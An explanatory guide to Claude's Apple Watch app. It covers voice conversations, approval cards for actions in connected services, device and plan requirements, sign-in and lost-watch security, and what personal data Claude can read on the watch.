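# Claude on Apple Watch: voice conversations and approving actions from the wrist

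## What did Anthropic release, and who can use it?

Claude for Apple Watch is an app for talking from the wrist with Claude, the AI assistant made by the San Francisco company Anthropic. Anthropic released it on December 1, 2026, the date of MacRumors' launch report, *Anthropic Launches Claude App for Apple Watch* (2026). The user starts a new conversation or picks up a recent one, speaks, and hears Claude answer. If the user asks Claude to send a message through another service, for instance, the watch can show an approval card, a screen that shows the proposed action with buttons to allow or decline it.

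"Claude" is the name of both the assistant and the family of AI models behind it. These are large language models, programs that have learned from huge amounts of text to respond to requests in ordinary language. Haiku is the small, fast model, Opus is a larger one for hard problems, and Sonnet is between the two. Until December, most people used these models through Anthropic's website, desktop program or phone apps.

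Conversation on the watch uses voice mode, a Claude feature, still in beta, in which the user speaks and Claude answers aloud. It differs from dictation, which only turns speech into text for the user to send. According to Anthropic's help page *Use voice mode*, the chat history keeps a text transcript of everything said, and a user can switch between typing and talking within one conversation without losing the context. This matters more on a watch than elsewhere because someone can type out a long problem at a desk, then ask a follow-up question on a walk without explaining it again.

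A language model by itself only produces words. To search or change a person's email, Claude needs a connected tool, which is an outside service, such as Gmail or Slack, that the user has linked to Claude. Anthropic calls the link a connector. Claude sends the service a request in a fixed format, such as a search for certain messages or text to post. The service carries out the request, and Claude uses the result in its reply.

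Some of these requests only read data, while others change something. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) record that until July 7, 2026, Claude could only search and read through the connector for Microsoft 365, Microsoft's package of office software. Since then, if administrators have agreed, Claude can also send email, manage calendar events, change mailbox settings, and create and update files. In Teams, the package's chat program, it can still only read. A bad summary of an email goes to the user, but a bad email sent by Claude goes to other people. An AI model acts in another service when it makes requests that change something, and these requests are the main reason for asking permission first.

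*Claude is now on Apple Watch* (Keverenge, 2026) describes Anthropic's demonstration video for the watch, which includes both kinds of action. Claude checks the rollout of a mobile app, raises it from 10% to 25%, and notifies the team's launch channel. (Developers often give a new version to a small share of users first and widen the release if nothing breaks.) Checking the rollout changes nothing, but raising it puts new software on many more people's phones, and the notice goes to the user's colleagues. Because Anthropic made the video, it shows what the company has in mind for the app but offers little evidence of how reliably a chain of actions like this works in daily use.

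### The path to the watch

Most of what the watch app does came to the phone first, in pieces, over about a year and a half.

The first piece was voice mode, which Anthropic announced as a beta for iPhone and Android on May 27, 2025, according to PPC Land's *Claude adds voice mode to mobile apps* (2025). VentureBeat's *Anthropic debuts conversational voice mode for Claude mobile apps* reported that at launch it worked only in English and only in the phone apps. Anyone could talk to Claude, but only paying subscribers could give it access to their Gmail, Google Calendar or Google Docs. In the promotional video's examples, Claude only retrieved information, finding upcoming appointments or presentation materials and reading out a summary. In September 2025 the phone apps also gained access to location and calendars, and the iPhone app to reminders.

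In January 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Cowork for longer tasks, first as a preview for Mac users on one of its more expensive plans. Users give Claude a whole task, such as building a client presentation from call transcripts, and it works through files, email and other tools until the task is done. At first Cowork ran on the user's own computer and stopped when the laptop closed. On July 7, 2026 Anthropic began bringing Cowork to phones and the web, with sessions that run on remote machines and continue when all the user's devices are off.

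A task that runs while its owner is in a meeting or on a train may need a decision from them. Anthropic addressed this by sending the question to the owner's phone, promising in *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web* that "Nothing ships until you've reviewed and approved it." According to the announcement, more than 90% of Cowork use is outside software development, mostly in everyday office work. So the people answering these questions are often not programmers, and they may be asked to approve a memo or a batch of emails.

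Two weeks later, on July 23, 2026, Anthropic opened voice mode to Opus and Sonnet. It had previously run only on Haiku, which Anthropic had picked for speed. *Think through hard problems in voice mode* (2026) also announced more languages, including French, Hindi and Japanese, and one connected tool for users of the free plan. The new suggested uses included asking Claude to push a meeting back by 30 minutes when running late, or to turn a conversation about a client pitch into a one-page document in the design program Canva. Claude would ask for permission before using a connected tool.

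On September 16, Anthropic also began merging Cowork into ordinary chats for Pro and Max subscribers, so that a quick question and a long task could share one conversation. Voice mode works in these combined conversations but not in the separate Cowork product, where users have only dictation.

By the autumn, phone users could talk to a capable model, have it act in other services, and approve its actions. The December release brought a version of this to the Apple Watch. *Anthropic Launches Claude for Apple Watch* (Levytam, 2026) lists voice conversations, recent chats and switching between models as features, and MacRumors also mentions settings for voice, language and speaking speed.

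### Which watches and phones it needs

According to Anthropic's help page, *Use Claude for Apple Watch*, the app requires a watch with watchOS 26 or later and an iPhone paired with the watch and running the latest version of the Claude app. watchOS, the Apple Watch's operating system, went directly from version 11 to version 26, so the requirement is less strict than it looks. The watch gets its Claude sign-in from the paired iPhone.

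Apple sells its watches in three lines: the numbered Series, the cheaper SE and the rugged Ultra. Claude works on fairly old models in all three, as Keverenge sets out, including some that cannot install watchOS 27, Apple's newest system. Apple dropped support for several older models with that version, which MacRumors' *watchOS 27 Drops Support for Apple Watch Series 8* (2026) called the biggest loss of support for the latest software in the watch's history.

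| Line | Can run Claude (watchOS 26 or later) | Can also install watchOS 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Series | Series 6 and later | Series 9 and later |
| SE | Second generation and later | Third generation |
| Ultra | All models | Ultra 2 and later |

The newest watch in the main line is the Series 12, which Apple (2026) introduced on September 9. Claude also works today on the Series 6, 7 and 8, the second-generation SE and the first Ultra, but these five models will get no further system upgrades. They would no longer be supported if Anthropic raised its minimum to watchOS 27.

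Apple also requires an iPhone 11 or later running iOS 26 for a watch on watchOS 26, according to AppleInsider's *Not all Apple Watches will get watchOS 26's best new features*. iClarified also lists the second-generation iPhone SE and later SE models. Anthropic has announced no app for Wear OS, Google's system for watches, so people with Android phones can't use Claude this way for now.

Setting up the app takes a few minutes:

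1. Update the Claude app on the iPhone.
2. Open it and sign in.
3. If Claude has not appeared on the watch, install it from Apple's Watch app on the iPhone.
4. Open Claude on the watch with the iPhone nearby.

The watch signs in automatically, without the user entering a password on it, and Anthropic emails the user about the new device. The app then works over Wi-Fi or a cellular connection when the phone is out of reach, but the watch needs the phone nearby about every 14 days to sign in again.

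Besides Anthropic's own app, Apple Watch users can reach Claude through Rover, which connects the watch directly to Anthropic's models but does not include an Anthropic subscription. According to the App Store's *Rover!* listing, the user supplies an API key, a secret code that identifies a customer's account with Anthropic's developer service, and pays Anthropic for each use. That suits people who already have such an account. The official app requires only an ordinary Claude login and opens the user's existing chats from other devices.

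### Plans, and the organizations left out

The app is available worldwide on every Claude plan: Free, Pro, Max and Ultra for individuals, and Team and Enterprise for organizations. Each plan's limits on voice mode are the same on the watch as on any other device. The free plan gives access to Haiku and one connected tool, and paid plans offer more models and allow more tools. On all plans, spoken conversations count toward the same usage limits as typed ones.

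The one-tool limit somewhat restricts what free users can do with a feature built around approving actions. A free user who has connected Gmail cannot also connect Slack. The rollout in Anthropic's video probably involves at least two services, one to control the app's release and one for the team's messages. If so, a free user could not repeat it.

The watch app is off by default on Enterprise plans, but an owner (someone with top administrative rights over the organization's account) can turn it on. Team plans, which also serve organizations, have the app without this step. Similarly, an owner must enable Cowork on phones and the web before Enterprise staff can use it there, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*.

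Some customers cannot have it at all. Anthropic excludes one version of its app, Claude for Intune, and five groups of organizations. Intune is Microsoft's service for managing the phones and apps that employees use for work. The organizations are those that:

- have enabled HIPAA, the setting for customers who handle patient data under the American health privacy law of that name. Anthropic has offered a version of its Enterprise plan for them since January 2026
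- use customer-managed encryption keys, an arrangement in which the customer controls the keys that make its stored data readable, and can withdraw them
- have set up their account for FERPA, the American law that protects students' education records
- have turned off Chat, the ordinary conversation with Claude
- block Claude Mobile, the phone apps.

The help page gives no reasons for these exclusions. The last two are fairly easy to explain, because a conversation on the watch is a chat and the watch depends on the phone app for sign-in. In the health, education and encryption cases, the customer has asked for special protection of its data. The likely reason for excluding them is that Anthropic has not yet extended those protections to a new device that records speech and stays signed in on someone's wrist, but this is an inference. It is also unclear whether the exclusions are permanent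 or apply only to the first release. For Enterprise, Anthropic says the app is off by default "at launch", which suggests that at least this setting may change.

These restrictions apply only to the organization's account. A nurse at a hospital that has enabled HIPAA cannot use the hospital's Claude account on a watch, but nothing in Anthropic's list prevents the nurse from setting up the app with a personal free plan. The hospital's arrangements for patient data would not cover anything the nurse says to Claude on that plan.

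## How does a spoken conversation on the watch work?

To start a conversation, the user taps "New session" or a recent chat and then speaks. The screen shows whether Claude is listening, thinking or talking.

iMagazine's *Claude trafił na Apple Watch* (2026), a Polish report on the launch, describes a shortcut on the watch face that starts a conversation with one tap. It also says the app starts listening as soon as it opens, but Anthropic's instructions say to tap "New session" first. Anthropic's instructions are probably the better guide to what most users will see.

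Suppose someone compares two job offers with Claude on a laptop one morning. On a walk that afternoon, they open the same chat on the watch and ask which offer would leave more money after rent. The model receives the morning's messages, including the salaries, along with the new question. The watch shows that Claude is listening while they speak, thinking while the model prepares an answer, and talking while they hear it. Then Claude listens again, and they can ask about the commute.

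During the conversation, the user can mute the microphone, change the volume, or end the session with a red button. Muting lets the user talk to someone nearby without Claude treating it as a question. The user can also open the settings, for instance to slow down Claude's speech. If music or a phone call interrupts, the conversation sometimes continues by itself afterwards. If it doesn't, the user taps "Resume".

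### Detecting the end of a turn

Claude's voice mode is turn-based, as an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed to Engadget for *Claude's voice mode just got smarter*. It listens, processes what it heard, then speaks, so it has to detect when the user has finished, which is hard to do well.

Anthropic has published little about how its system judges when a user has finished speaking, but OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has described the problem in its earlier voice systems. These used a very small model, called a turn detector, to make that judgment, and the much larger language model could start work only afterward. Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that a detector that guesses too soon cuts the user off, and one that guesses too late makes the system feel slow.

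The main clue that a speaker had finished was silence, but no single wait time suits both fluent and hesitant speakers. If a detector waits for half a second of silence, someone who says "Which one leaves more after rent and..." and stops for a second to remember the train fare will get an answer before finishing the question. A two-second wait lets that person finish, but it delays every answer by at least two seconds, even the answer to a simple question about the weather.

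Noise makes the end of a turn harder to detect. OpenAI's earlier systems could mistake background noise or a brief pause for the end of a turn, according to its *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). Noise could plausibly cause the opposite error too, where the detector misses the end of a turn because a passing bus fills the silence.

Claude has some of the same weaknesses. Anthropic says Claude responds to natural pauses and is designed not to cut people off, but the same help page includes advice for users whom Claude keeps interrupting. Anthropic suggests pausing less between thoughts or moving somewhere quieter, because background noise can cause false interruptions. Users can also switch to push-to-talk, holding a button while they speak and releasing it to send, so Claude doesn't have to guess when they have finished. Anthropic recommends this for busy streets and crowded rooms.

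People are likely to use a watch in those places, but Anthropic doesn't list push-to-talk among the watch app's controls. If it is missing, the nearest substitute is the mute button, which can keep street noise out while Claude is talking but can't signal that a question is finished. It also helps to plan the whole question before speaking and to split it into parts, asking them one at a time.

If a user gets cut off or Claude's answer is heading in the wrong direction, the user can start speaking, and Claude will stop and listen.

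### How full duplex differs

The user can interrupt Claude, but the conversation is still turn-based. When the user speaks over Claude, Claude's turn ends and the user's begins. A full-duplex system can take in speech while it is talking. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* explains that the term comes from telecommunications, where it describes a line that carries signals in both directions at once.

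OpenAI moved ChatGPT to this design on July 8, 2026, with a family of voice models called GPT-Live. The model processes incoming sound continuously and chooses many times per second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool. The audio does not pass through a separate turn detector. If the user pauses mid-thought, the model can wait or say "mhmm" to show that it is following.

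GPT-Live also differs in that it passes hard questions to a stronger model in the background (GPT-5.5 at launch) and can keep talking until the result arrives. In Claude's voice mode, the model the user selected produces the answer, and the user waits for it. One advantage of Claude's approach is that the user knows which model is answering.

Full duplex does better in the published measurements. In OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), GPT-Live-1 scores 30 percentage points higher than the company's GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full Duplex Bench, which tests how a voice system handles pauses, turn-taking, interruptions and the small sounds that listeners make. Speak, a language-lesson company, found that GPT-Live interrupted its learners almost 80% less often than earlier turn-based systems had. Language learners hesitate a lot, so they probably benefit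 more from the change than fluent speakers would. Neither comparison included Claude.

The device and the server must set up a connection before a conversation can start, which causes some delay. Uberti and Malkani report that OpenAI cut this step from six network round trips to one. If each round trip took a tenth of a second, this would save half a second at the start of every conversation. That would matter more on a watch than at a desk, since people tend to use a watch for short exchanges.

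Reviewers who compared the phone versions in July had a similar view. Based on the design, Engadget expected Claude to feel less natural to talk to than ChatGPT. Kobsik (2026), in *Claude's voice mode now runs on Anthropic's most capable models*, wrote that both OpenAI's and Google's voice modes felt more natural in practice, and attributed this to better speech processing. Kobsik put Claude ahead on connected tools because it was the only one of the three that let users compose and save an email by voice. That lead may have shrunk, because by early August ChatGPT's voice mode could control a user's computer through its desktop app.

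Both reviews are more than four months older than the watch app, and Anthropic told Engadget at the time that it would have more to share about voice later in the year. So the watch app could work somewhat better than the July version, but nobody appears to have published timings or error counts for the watch app yet.

### Which model answers

Someone who types a question can look at something else until the reply appears, but in a spoken conversation a few seconds of silence can feel as if something has gone wrong. That explains the early choice of Haiku, a fast model. According to Engadget, it handled simple spoken questions but could struggle with more complicated ones.

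After Anthropic added hands-free conversation earlier in 2026, users began to talk through business problems in longer sessions. Anthropic cited this as background when it added Opus and Sonnet in July. Voice mode uses the fastest version of the selected model to limit the delay, but Anthropic has not explained what makes that version faster. If it spends less time reasoning, a spoken answer from Opus could be less thorough than a typed one, and users may want to ask again in text when making a decision about a job.

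Free users have only Haiku. On paid plans, a voice conversation starts with the model the user last chose in text chat, and the user can switch partway through. The menu lists models by name only, and voice mode automatically uses the newest generation of each. In early November 2026 these were Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. Claude Fable, a more powerful model, is not available in voice mode, so someone who uses it at a desk has to continue with a different model on the watch.

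Speech and text share one usage limit, so heavy typing in the morning leaves less for a spoken conversation in the afternoon. Reaching the limit can look like a technical problem. When Claude stops responding in voice mode, Anthropic tells users to first check whether they have reached the limit.

### Languages

Voice mode works in at least ten languages: English, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Brazilian Portuguese and Spanish (Latin American and European). All are available on the free plan, though everything except English is still in beta. The list Anthropic published in July did not include Polish, the language of iMagazine's readers.

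Claude does not detect the spoken language automatically. A user who changes from English to French may get a poor result, probably because the system is still matching the sounds to English words. The user has to choose French in the watch app's voice settings or ask Claude aloud to switch.

Changing the language of the Claude app's menus does not change the language of voice mode. Someone who has used the app in German for a year may still need to select German for voice mode before their first spoken conversation. It makes sense to do this before leaving the house.

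### What to ask aloud

Speaking is a fast way to ask a question on a watch, but a long answer takes longer to hear than to read. At 150 words per minute, an ordinary speaking pace, a 150-word answer takes one minute to hear. At 240 words per minute, a typical speed for an adult reading English silently, the same answer takes about 38 seconds to read. Raising the speaking speed narrows the gap but doesn't close it. These times are estimates because Claude's pace depends on the voice and speed the user has chosen.

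| Length of answer | Heard at 150 words per minute | Heard at 180 words per minute | Read at 240 words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 20 seconds | 17 seconds | 13 seconds |
| 150 words | 60 seconds | 50 seconds | 38 seconds |
| 500 words | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 2 minutes 47 seconds | 2 minutes 5 seconds |

The gap between reading and listening is often wider in practice, because a reader can skip ahead. Someone who wants one figure from a 500-word answer can find it on a page in a few seconds, but a listener has to wait for it or interrupt, and has to ask again if they miss it.

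The length of the answer also matters more than the delay before it. Suppose the user takes 8 seconds to ask about the two job offers, the system waits 1 second to confirm the question is over, and the model takes 3 seconds to prepare its answer. With a 150-word answer, the exchange lasts 72 seconds. Eliminating the wait and the preparation would save 4 seconds, while asking for a 50-word answer would save 40. Adding "in two sentences" to a question is probably the most useful habit for anyone who talks to Claude on a watch.

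Gizchina's *Claude Arrives on Apple Watch With Voice AI for Free Users* (2026) similarly calls a watch the wrong place for long AI answers but a sensible one for quick questions, ideas and short conversations. Its writer, who installed the app on an Apple Watch Ultra, also considers the option to continue an existing chat more useful than it may seem.

Spoken conversations can cover serious subjects even though the answers are short. Anthropic's *How to choose between voice mode and dictation* recommends voice for thinking through a decision, rehearsing an interview or a negotiation, and practicing a language. In a rehearsal, Claude plays the other side and asks questions that the user has not prepared for. This suits voice because each turn is short and speaking is part of what the user wants to practice. Voice also works well for talking through a meeting right after it ends, while the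 details are fresh. The user can ask for the decisions and next steps in writing later.

Plans, tables and drafts are better on a larger screen, where the user can see, copy and edit them. A table comparing two job offers by salary, rent, commuting time and vacation days has eight entries, and few people could remember them all after hearing them once. Web addresses and code are also easier to type than to say. Even in voice mode on other devices, Claude can't show every result from a connected tool on screen.

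Many tasks include both kinds of work. The user in the example could build the table at the laptop, talk through the doubtful points on the walk, and ask Claude to sum up the decision. The summary would be in the same chat, where the user could read and correct it before putting it in an email to either employer.

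## How does the watch work without the iPhone, and what if it is lost?

Claude on Apple Watch works with the iPhone left at home if the watch has a network connection and a valid sign-in to the user's Claude account. Every conversation needs the connection because the models run on remote servers. The sign-in comes from the paired iPhone and can expire, after which Claude won't work on the watch even with a strong signal.

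### Getting online

When the iPhone is within Bluetooth range, about 10 meters, the watch uses the phone's connection. Beyond that, it uses Wi-Fi if it's available. Without Wi-Fi, a cellular model with a mobile plan can use the mobile network. Apple says the watch switches between these automatically to save power.

Apple sells watches with and without cellular. Those without it, usually called GPS-only, can find their position by satellite but can't send or receive data that way. GeekRadar's *Claude can chat from your Apple Watch with the iPhone at home* (2026) points out that this matters more on a walk than at home.

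| With the phone left behind | GPS-only watch | Cellular watch with a plan |
|---|---|---|
| At home | Works on the home Wi-Fi | Works on the home Wi-Fi |
| On a walk | Works only near a Wi-Fi network it can join | Works wherever the carrier has coverage |
| Abroad | Works only near a Wi-Fi network it can join | Also works on a local phone network, if the carrier and the watch model allow it |

At home the phone can even be off, because third-party apps that support Wi-Fi don't need it, according to Apple.

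Wi-Fi is less dependable away from home. The watch can join networks that the iPhone has used before, and the user can add others by entering a password on the watch. It can't join public networks that require a login or a subscription, which Apple says are common in hotels, schools and stores. A phone can usually get through a hotel's login page, and a watch near the phone can use its connection. A GPS-only watch taken to the hotel gym without the phone can't get online through that Wi-Fi.

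A cellular watch avoids most of these problems, but its plan normally has to be with the same carrier as the iPhone, and prepaid accounts don't currently qualify. Cellular service works abroad only if the carrier offers roaming for watches. The owner must also add the watch to the phone's roaming plan and turn on Data Roaming in the watch's settings.

Even then, the watch may lack the right radio frequencies. No Apple Watch covers all the frequencies that phone networks use around the world, so Apple makes separate cellular models for the Americas, mainland China, and Europe and Asia Pacific. A watch bought in Chicago may have patchy service or none in Rome, even if its owner's iPhone works there. It makes sense to ask the carrier before a trip. Long periods on cellular also use more battery, so someone planning an hour of conversation on a hike will want to start with a well-charged watch.

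### How the phone signs the watch in

People normally sign in to Claude on a new device with a Google account or a link sent to their email address. Either would be awkward on a watch, so the Claude app on the phone signs the watch in instead, at setup and then about every 14 days.

On claude.ai, by contrast, a login lasts 28 days, and using the site restarts the 28 days, according to Anthropic's *How do I log out of all active sessions?* Someone who opens the site every week may never have to log in again. Using the watch doesn't appear to have the same effect. A person who talks to Claude every day over cellular, but always leaves the phone at home, would still have to bring the watch and phone together about every two weeks.

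Most people carry their phone and will never notice the 14-day sign-in limit. It could surprise someone who leaves the phone behind for a long trip, partly because Anthropic doesn't explain when the 14 days start. They may restart whenever the watch is near the phone, or only after the old sign-in expires. In the second case, a watch that last signed in 10 days before the trip would have only about four days left.

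If the watch shows "Looking for iPhone…", the user needs to bring it near the phone and open Claude on the phone. A traveler who sees this message while their phone is in another country can't use Claude on the watch until they get home.

### The email about a new watch

The email that reports a new watch gives its location as "Unknown location", which Anthropic says is expected, without explaining why. Anthropic's *Managing your active sessions* says that the list of logged-in devices shows an approximate location based on each device's IP address, the number that identifies its internet connection. The watch signs in through the phone, so Anthropic's system may not have an address for the watch itself at that moment.

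The email can also come more than once for the same watch. Anthropic sends it the first time an iPhone signs the watch in, after the user reinstalls Claude, and occasionally when the iPhone renews its security key.

However, the user would get the same email about a new Apple Watch in an unknown location if someone else's watch gained access to the account, so they have to judge mainly by timing. An email that arrives two minutes after the user reinstalls the app is almost certainly harmless, but an unexpected one could mean either a renewed key or an intruder.

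Because a watch gets its sign-in from an iPhone, an intruder who connected a watch has probably already signed in to the account on an iPhone. Removing only the watch would leave that phone connected. This may be why Anthropic tells people who don't recognize a new watch to log out of all devices. They can do this under Settings > Account on claude.ai, but not in the phone apps. They will then have to sign in again on every device. Changing the password of the Google or email account they sign in with is also wise, since an intruder with access to that account could log in again.

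### Signing out for good

The same settings page lets users end the session on a single device. A laptop then stays signed out until someone logs in again, but a watch may sign in again by itself once it is near the iPhone, because the phone is still signed in to Claude.

There are two ways to make it last:

- Sign out of Claude on the iPhone. This signs out the watch too.
- Remove Claude from the watch, using the Watch app on the iPhone. Claude stays available on the phone.

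The second option suits someone who tries Claude on the watch and decides against it. Someone selling the watch or giving it away should unpair it from the phone, which erases everything on the watch.

### What someone could do with a lost watch

An owner might take the watch off at the gym and drive home with only the phone. Whether someone who finds the watch can reach Claude depends mostly on whether it is locked.

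If a lost watch is unlocked, online and still signed in, the finder can open the owner's recent chats and ask about them. In the chat about the job offers, asking "What salaries did I mention?" would probably reveal both figures. Depending on the owner's settings, the finder could also ask about calendar events and reminders, or have Claude search a connected tool such as Gmail.

The finder might also be able to act in the owner's name, because Claude's requests for permission to send a message appear as approval cards on the watch. Anthropic's instructions for the card don't mention a passcode or any other check on who taps the button. Approval cards protect the owner against mistakes by Claude, but not against someone else using the watch.

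The watch's own lock is therefore the main defense. According to Apple's *System security for watchOS*, a watch with Wrist Detection on locks automatically soon after it leaves the wrist. Wrist Detection is on by default, so if the watch on the bench had a passcode, it would normally have locked before anyone found it. A thief who pulls a watch off someone's arm may still have a short time to use it before it locks.

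Some owners turn off Wrist Detection, which stops the watch from locking by itself. Apple Pay then asks for the passcode at each payment, according to Apple's user guide, but Anthropic describes no similar check for Claude. Someone who finds such a watch might therefore be able to read the owner's chats. Employers can prevent this on watches they manage, because Apple lets them enforce Wrist Detection.

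Another setting, Unlock with iPhone, unlocks the watch when the owner unlocks the phone within Bluetooth range. It saves entering the passcode every morning. But if a colleague put on the owner's watch in the same office, the owner could accidentally unlock it for them by unlocking the phone. In the gym example, this risk ends once the owner has driven away.

The owner can turn on Erase Data, which wipes the watch after 10 wrong passcode attempts in a row, according to Apple's guide to the Apple Watch Ultra. A four-digit passcode has 10,000 possible combinations, so someone who finds the watch would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing a random one before the watch is erased. The chance is much higher if the passcode is the owner's birthday and the finder knows it. Owners who want more protection can set a longer passcode.

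### What to do, and in what order

Anthropic advises ending the Claude session first and then marking the watch as lost:

1. Go to claude.ai and open Settings > Account.
2. Find the Apple Watch under "Active sessions" or "Where you're logged in", and select "Terminate" from its menu.
3. Open Apple's Find My app, or iCloud.com/find in a browser, and select the watch.
4. Turn on Lost Mode, adding a phone number and a message for whoever finds it.

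Lost Mode locks the watch with its passcode and suspends payments from cards in Apple Pay, according to Apple. Owners who never set a passcode are prompted to create one, according to iDownloadBlog's *How to find your lost Apple Watch*. The lock takes effect only if the watch is online. If it's offline, the contact message appears once the watch reconnects.

This is a good reason to end the Claude session first. Doing so cuts off access to the account and should work even if the watch can't be reached. While the watch is offline, a finder can't talk to Claude. If they later connect the unlocked watch to their own Wi-Fi, they shouldn't be able to use Claude, even if the Lost Mode lock hasn't arrived yet. The owner shouldn't put off Lost Mode, though, because it also protects messages and payments.

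Ending the session works well in the gym example because the owner has taken the phone home. It works less well if the watch is near the phone, such as under a car seat or in a colleague's desk drawer, because the watch can sign in again. The owner can prevent this by signing out of Claude on the phone until the watch is found.

The worst case is the theft of both the watch and the iPhone. If the owner terminates only the watch's session, the iPhone stays signed in and can restore the watch's access. The owner should instead borrow a computer, go to claude.ai and log out of all devices, which signs out the iPhone too. The owner should also put both devices in Lost Mode.

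Find My can also erase the watch, but it is better to try to locate it first, because Find My can't show an erased watch on a map or make it play a sound. Activation Lock, which ties the watch to its owner's Apple account, can still stop other people from pairing it with their own phones, according to Apple. All of this requires Find My to have been on before the loss. If it was off, Apple has no other service that can track the watch, but the owner can still end the Claude session.

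If the gym returns the watch, the owner can turn off Lost Mode by entering the passcode. Claude should sign in again once the phone is near.

### How much the 14-day limit helps

A watch away from its iPhone loses access to Claude after about two weeks at most. This limit helps most when the owner does nothing. Someone may not notice for a week that an old watch is missing, or may not know they can end its session from a browser.

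How long a finder would have access depends on when the watch renews its 14-day sign-in, the same undocumented detail that affects travelers. If the watch renews only when the old sign-in expires, one lost at a random moment would have about seven days left on average. If the 14 days restart whenever the watch is near the phone, a watch lost on the way home from the gym would have nearly the full two weeks.

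Either period is far longer than a curious or dishonest person needs to ask Claude for two salaries or send an embarrassing message to the owner's team, each of which takes less than a minute. The limit can't undo those actions, and it may not undo a standing approval that the finder gave, since that choice applies to the owner's whole account. It also doesn't protect against someone at home or at work who uses the watch near the owner's phone, where the sign-in can keep renewing.

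A shorter limit would reduce the risk only somewhat and would make the watch less useful. With a one-day limit, a user couldn't leave the phone at home for a weekend, and a thief would still have hours with an unlocked watch. A passcode with Wrist Detection locks the watch within moments of it leaving the wrist, and unlocking it takes the owner a few taps each morning. Anthropic recommends using both, and for anyone who has connected their email to Claude, they matter far more than the 14-day limit.

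## What personal information can Claude read on the watch?

Claude can read the user's location, calendar and reminders on the watch. Each needs two permissions, one in Claude's settings and one from Apple.

Claude's settings are in the iPhone app, under Settings > Connectors, where Anthropic offers three choices:

- "Always": Claude reads the information without asking.
- "Ask": Claude asks each time.
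- "Never": Claude doesn't read it.

Apple's permission controls whether an app can get the information at all, and Claude may request that permission the first time. If the user refuses, choosing "Always" in Claude's own settings has no effect. The two settings are easy to confuse because Apple's settings for Claude on the iPhone also include a "Never" option, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude with iOS apps*.

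On the iPhone, Claude gets the current location only when a request calls for it, such as a search for nearby restaurants, so "Always" doesn't mean constant tracking. The watch app probably works the same way. But the chat keeps a record of the tools Claude used, so an old conversation about dinner may reveal where the user was that evening.

Someone who is out with only the watch can't change Claude's settings. If they chose "Never" for location and now need to find a pharmacy, the simplest fix is to tell Claude which street they are on. People on Team and Enterprise plans always have to say where they are, because Anthropic doesn't offer them location on the watch or the phone. This restriction doesn't apply to their calendar and reminders.

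### One unshared calendar blocks the rest

The iPhone app lets users choose which calendars to share with Claude. On the watch, Claude can read calendars only if the user has selected all of them.

Suppose someone has calendars for work, family, a running club and medical appointments, and shares all but the medical one. On the watch, Claude can't read any of the four, so it can't even answer a question about tomorrow's work meetings.

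To use the calendar on the watch, this person has to share the medical calendar too. Because the choice is in the iPhone app, Claude can probably read the medical appointments on the phone as well. Choosing "Ask" helps only a little, because the user can decline each request but Anthropic describes no way to approve it for only some calendars. Anyone who wants to keep one calendar private is better off asking about their schedule on the phone.

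Anthropic doesn't explain the rule. One possible reason is that the watch app can't yet filter calendars individually. If so, blocking them all is safer than reading one the user deliberately left out.

A user who doesn't know the rule may think Claude is broken. To check, they can open Claude's settings on the watch and look under "On this device". A row there shows "Needs all calendars selected" if the user has left some out, or "Needs system permissions" if Apple's permission is missing.

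Anthropic doesn't describe how Claude answers aloud in these cases. If Claude wrongly told someone that tomorrow was free, they could miss an appointment. As a low-stakes test, GeekRadar suggests asking Claude what is next on the calendar and checking whether the answer reflects the right calendars.

### Reading without changing

On the watch, Claude can read reminders and calendar events but can't create or change them, so it can't carry out a request like "Remind me to call the dentist at two." On the iPhone, it can also create and change them.

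| Information | Claude on the watch | Claude on the iPhone |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Reads it, except on Team and Enterprise | Reads it, except on Team and Enterprise |
| Calendar | Reads events if the user has selected all calendars | Reads, creates and edits events |
| Reminders | Reads them | Reads, creates and edits them, but can't create a new list |
| Health and fitness | Anthropic lists no access | Reads data for Pro and Max subscribers in the US |

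After testing the app, the endurance-sports site the5krunner also described calendars as read-only in *Apple Watch gets Claude* (2026). For now, the user can talk through a plan on the watch, then open the same chat on the phone and ask Claude to add the events.

### Moving a meeting in Google Calendar

The read-only rule seems to conflict with Anthropic's July example for voice mode, in which Claude pushes back a meeting on Google Calendar.

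This is because Claude can access a calendar in two ways. The settings above control its access to the calendar on the user's Apple device, but Claude can also use Google Calendar as a connected tool. The same meeting can be available both ways because Apple's Calendar app can show events from a Google account.

Anthropic doesn't specify whether Claude can change a connected Google Calendar from the watch. Its watch guide says Claude can't create or change calendar events there, but that statement doesn't mention Google and appears in a passage about the device's own location, calendar and reminders. Elsewhere, the guide describes connected tools that can take actions, such as sending a message. Anthropic also says connected tools work the same way in voice mode as in typed chats.

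So the Google route may well work on the watch, but Anthropic wrote its examples for phones, computers and the web before the watch app existed. The5krunner's finding is consistent with the route working or not, since "calendars" could mean only calendars on the device.

A user can test whether Claude on the watch can move Google Calendar events by creating a dummy event there and asking Claude to move it. The options on the approval card can help identify which calendar Claude is trying to use. For connected tools they can include "Always allow", but for the device's own calendar they are only "Allow once" and "Decline". The user may want to check that the event moved before relying on this for a meeting with other people.

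Setting calendar access to "Never" probably blocks only one of the two routes. If Google Calendar is connected, Claude may still be able to read the same appointments through it. Keeping them from Claude entirely also requires disconnecting Google Calendar.

### Health and fitness data

Claude has been able to read health and fitness data on phones since January 12, 2026, for Pro and Max subscribers in the US. On an iPhone, the data comes from Apple's Health app. With permission, Claude can read data including steps, workouts, heart rate, blood pressure, weight, sleep and nutrition. It can't add or change entries.

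Anthropic's watch guide lists no access to Apple Health or to the watch's sensors, even though an Apple Watch records much of a person's health data itself. A runner who asks Claude for their current heart rate mid-run shouldn't count on an answer.

Users may still be able to discuss their training. If Claude has already analyzed a month of runs on the phone, the user can open that chat on the watch and ask about the results. Claude would only have the figures in the chat, though, so it wouldn't know about a run that finished ten minutes ago.

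Users can also link Claude to a fitness service, but this worked only partly when the5krunner tried it. Claude on the watch received data from COROS, which makes sports watches, and Stryd, which makes a running sensor. It never received data from Strava, a popular service for logging exercise, which was the data the reviewer wanted to talk about. This was one person's experience in the first day or so after release, so it may work for other Strava users.

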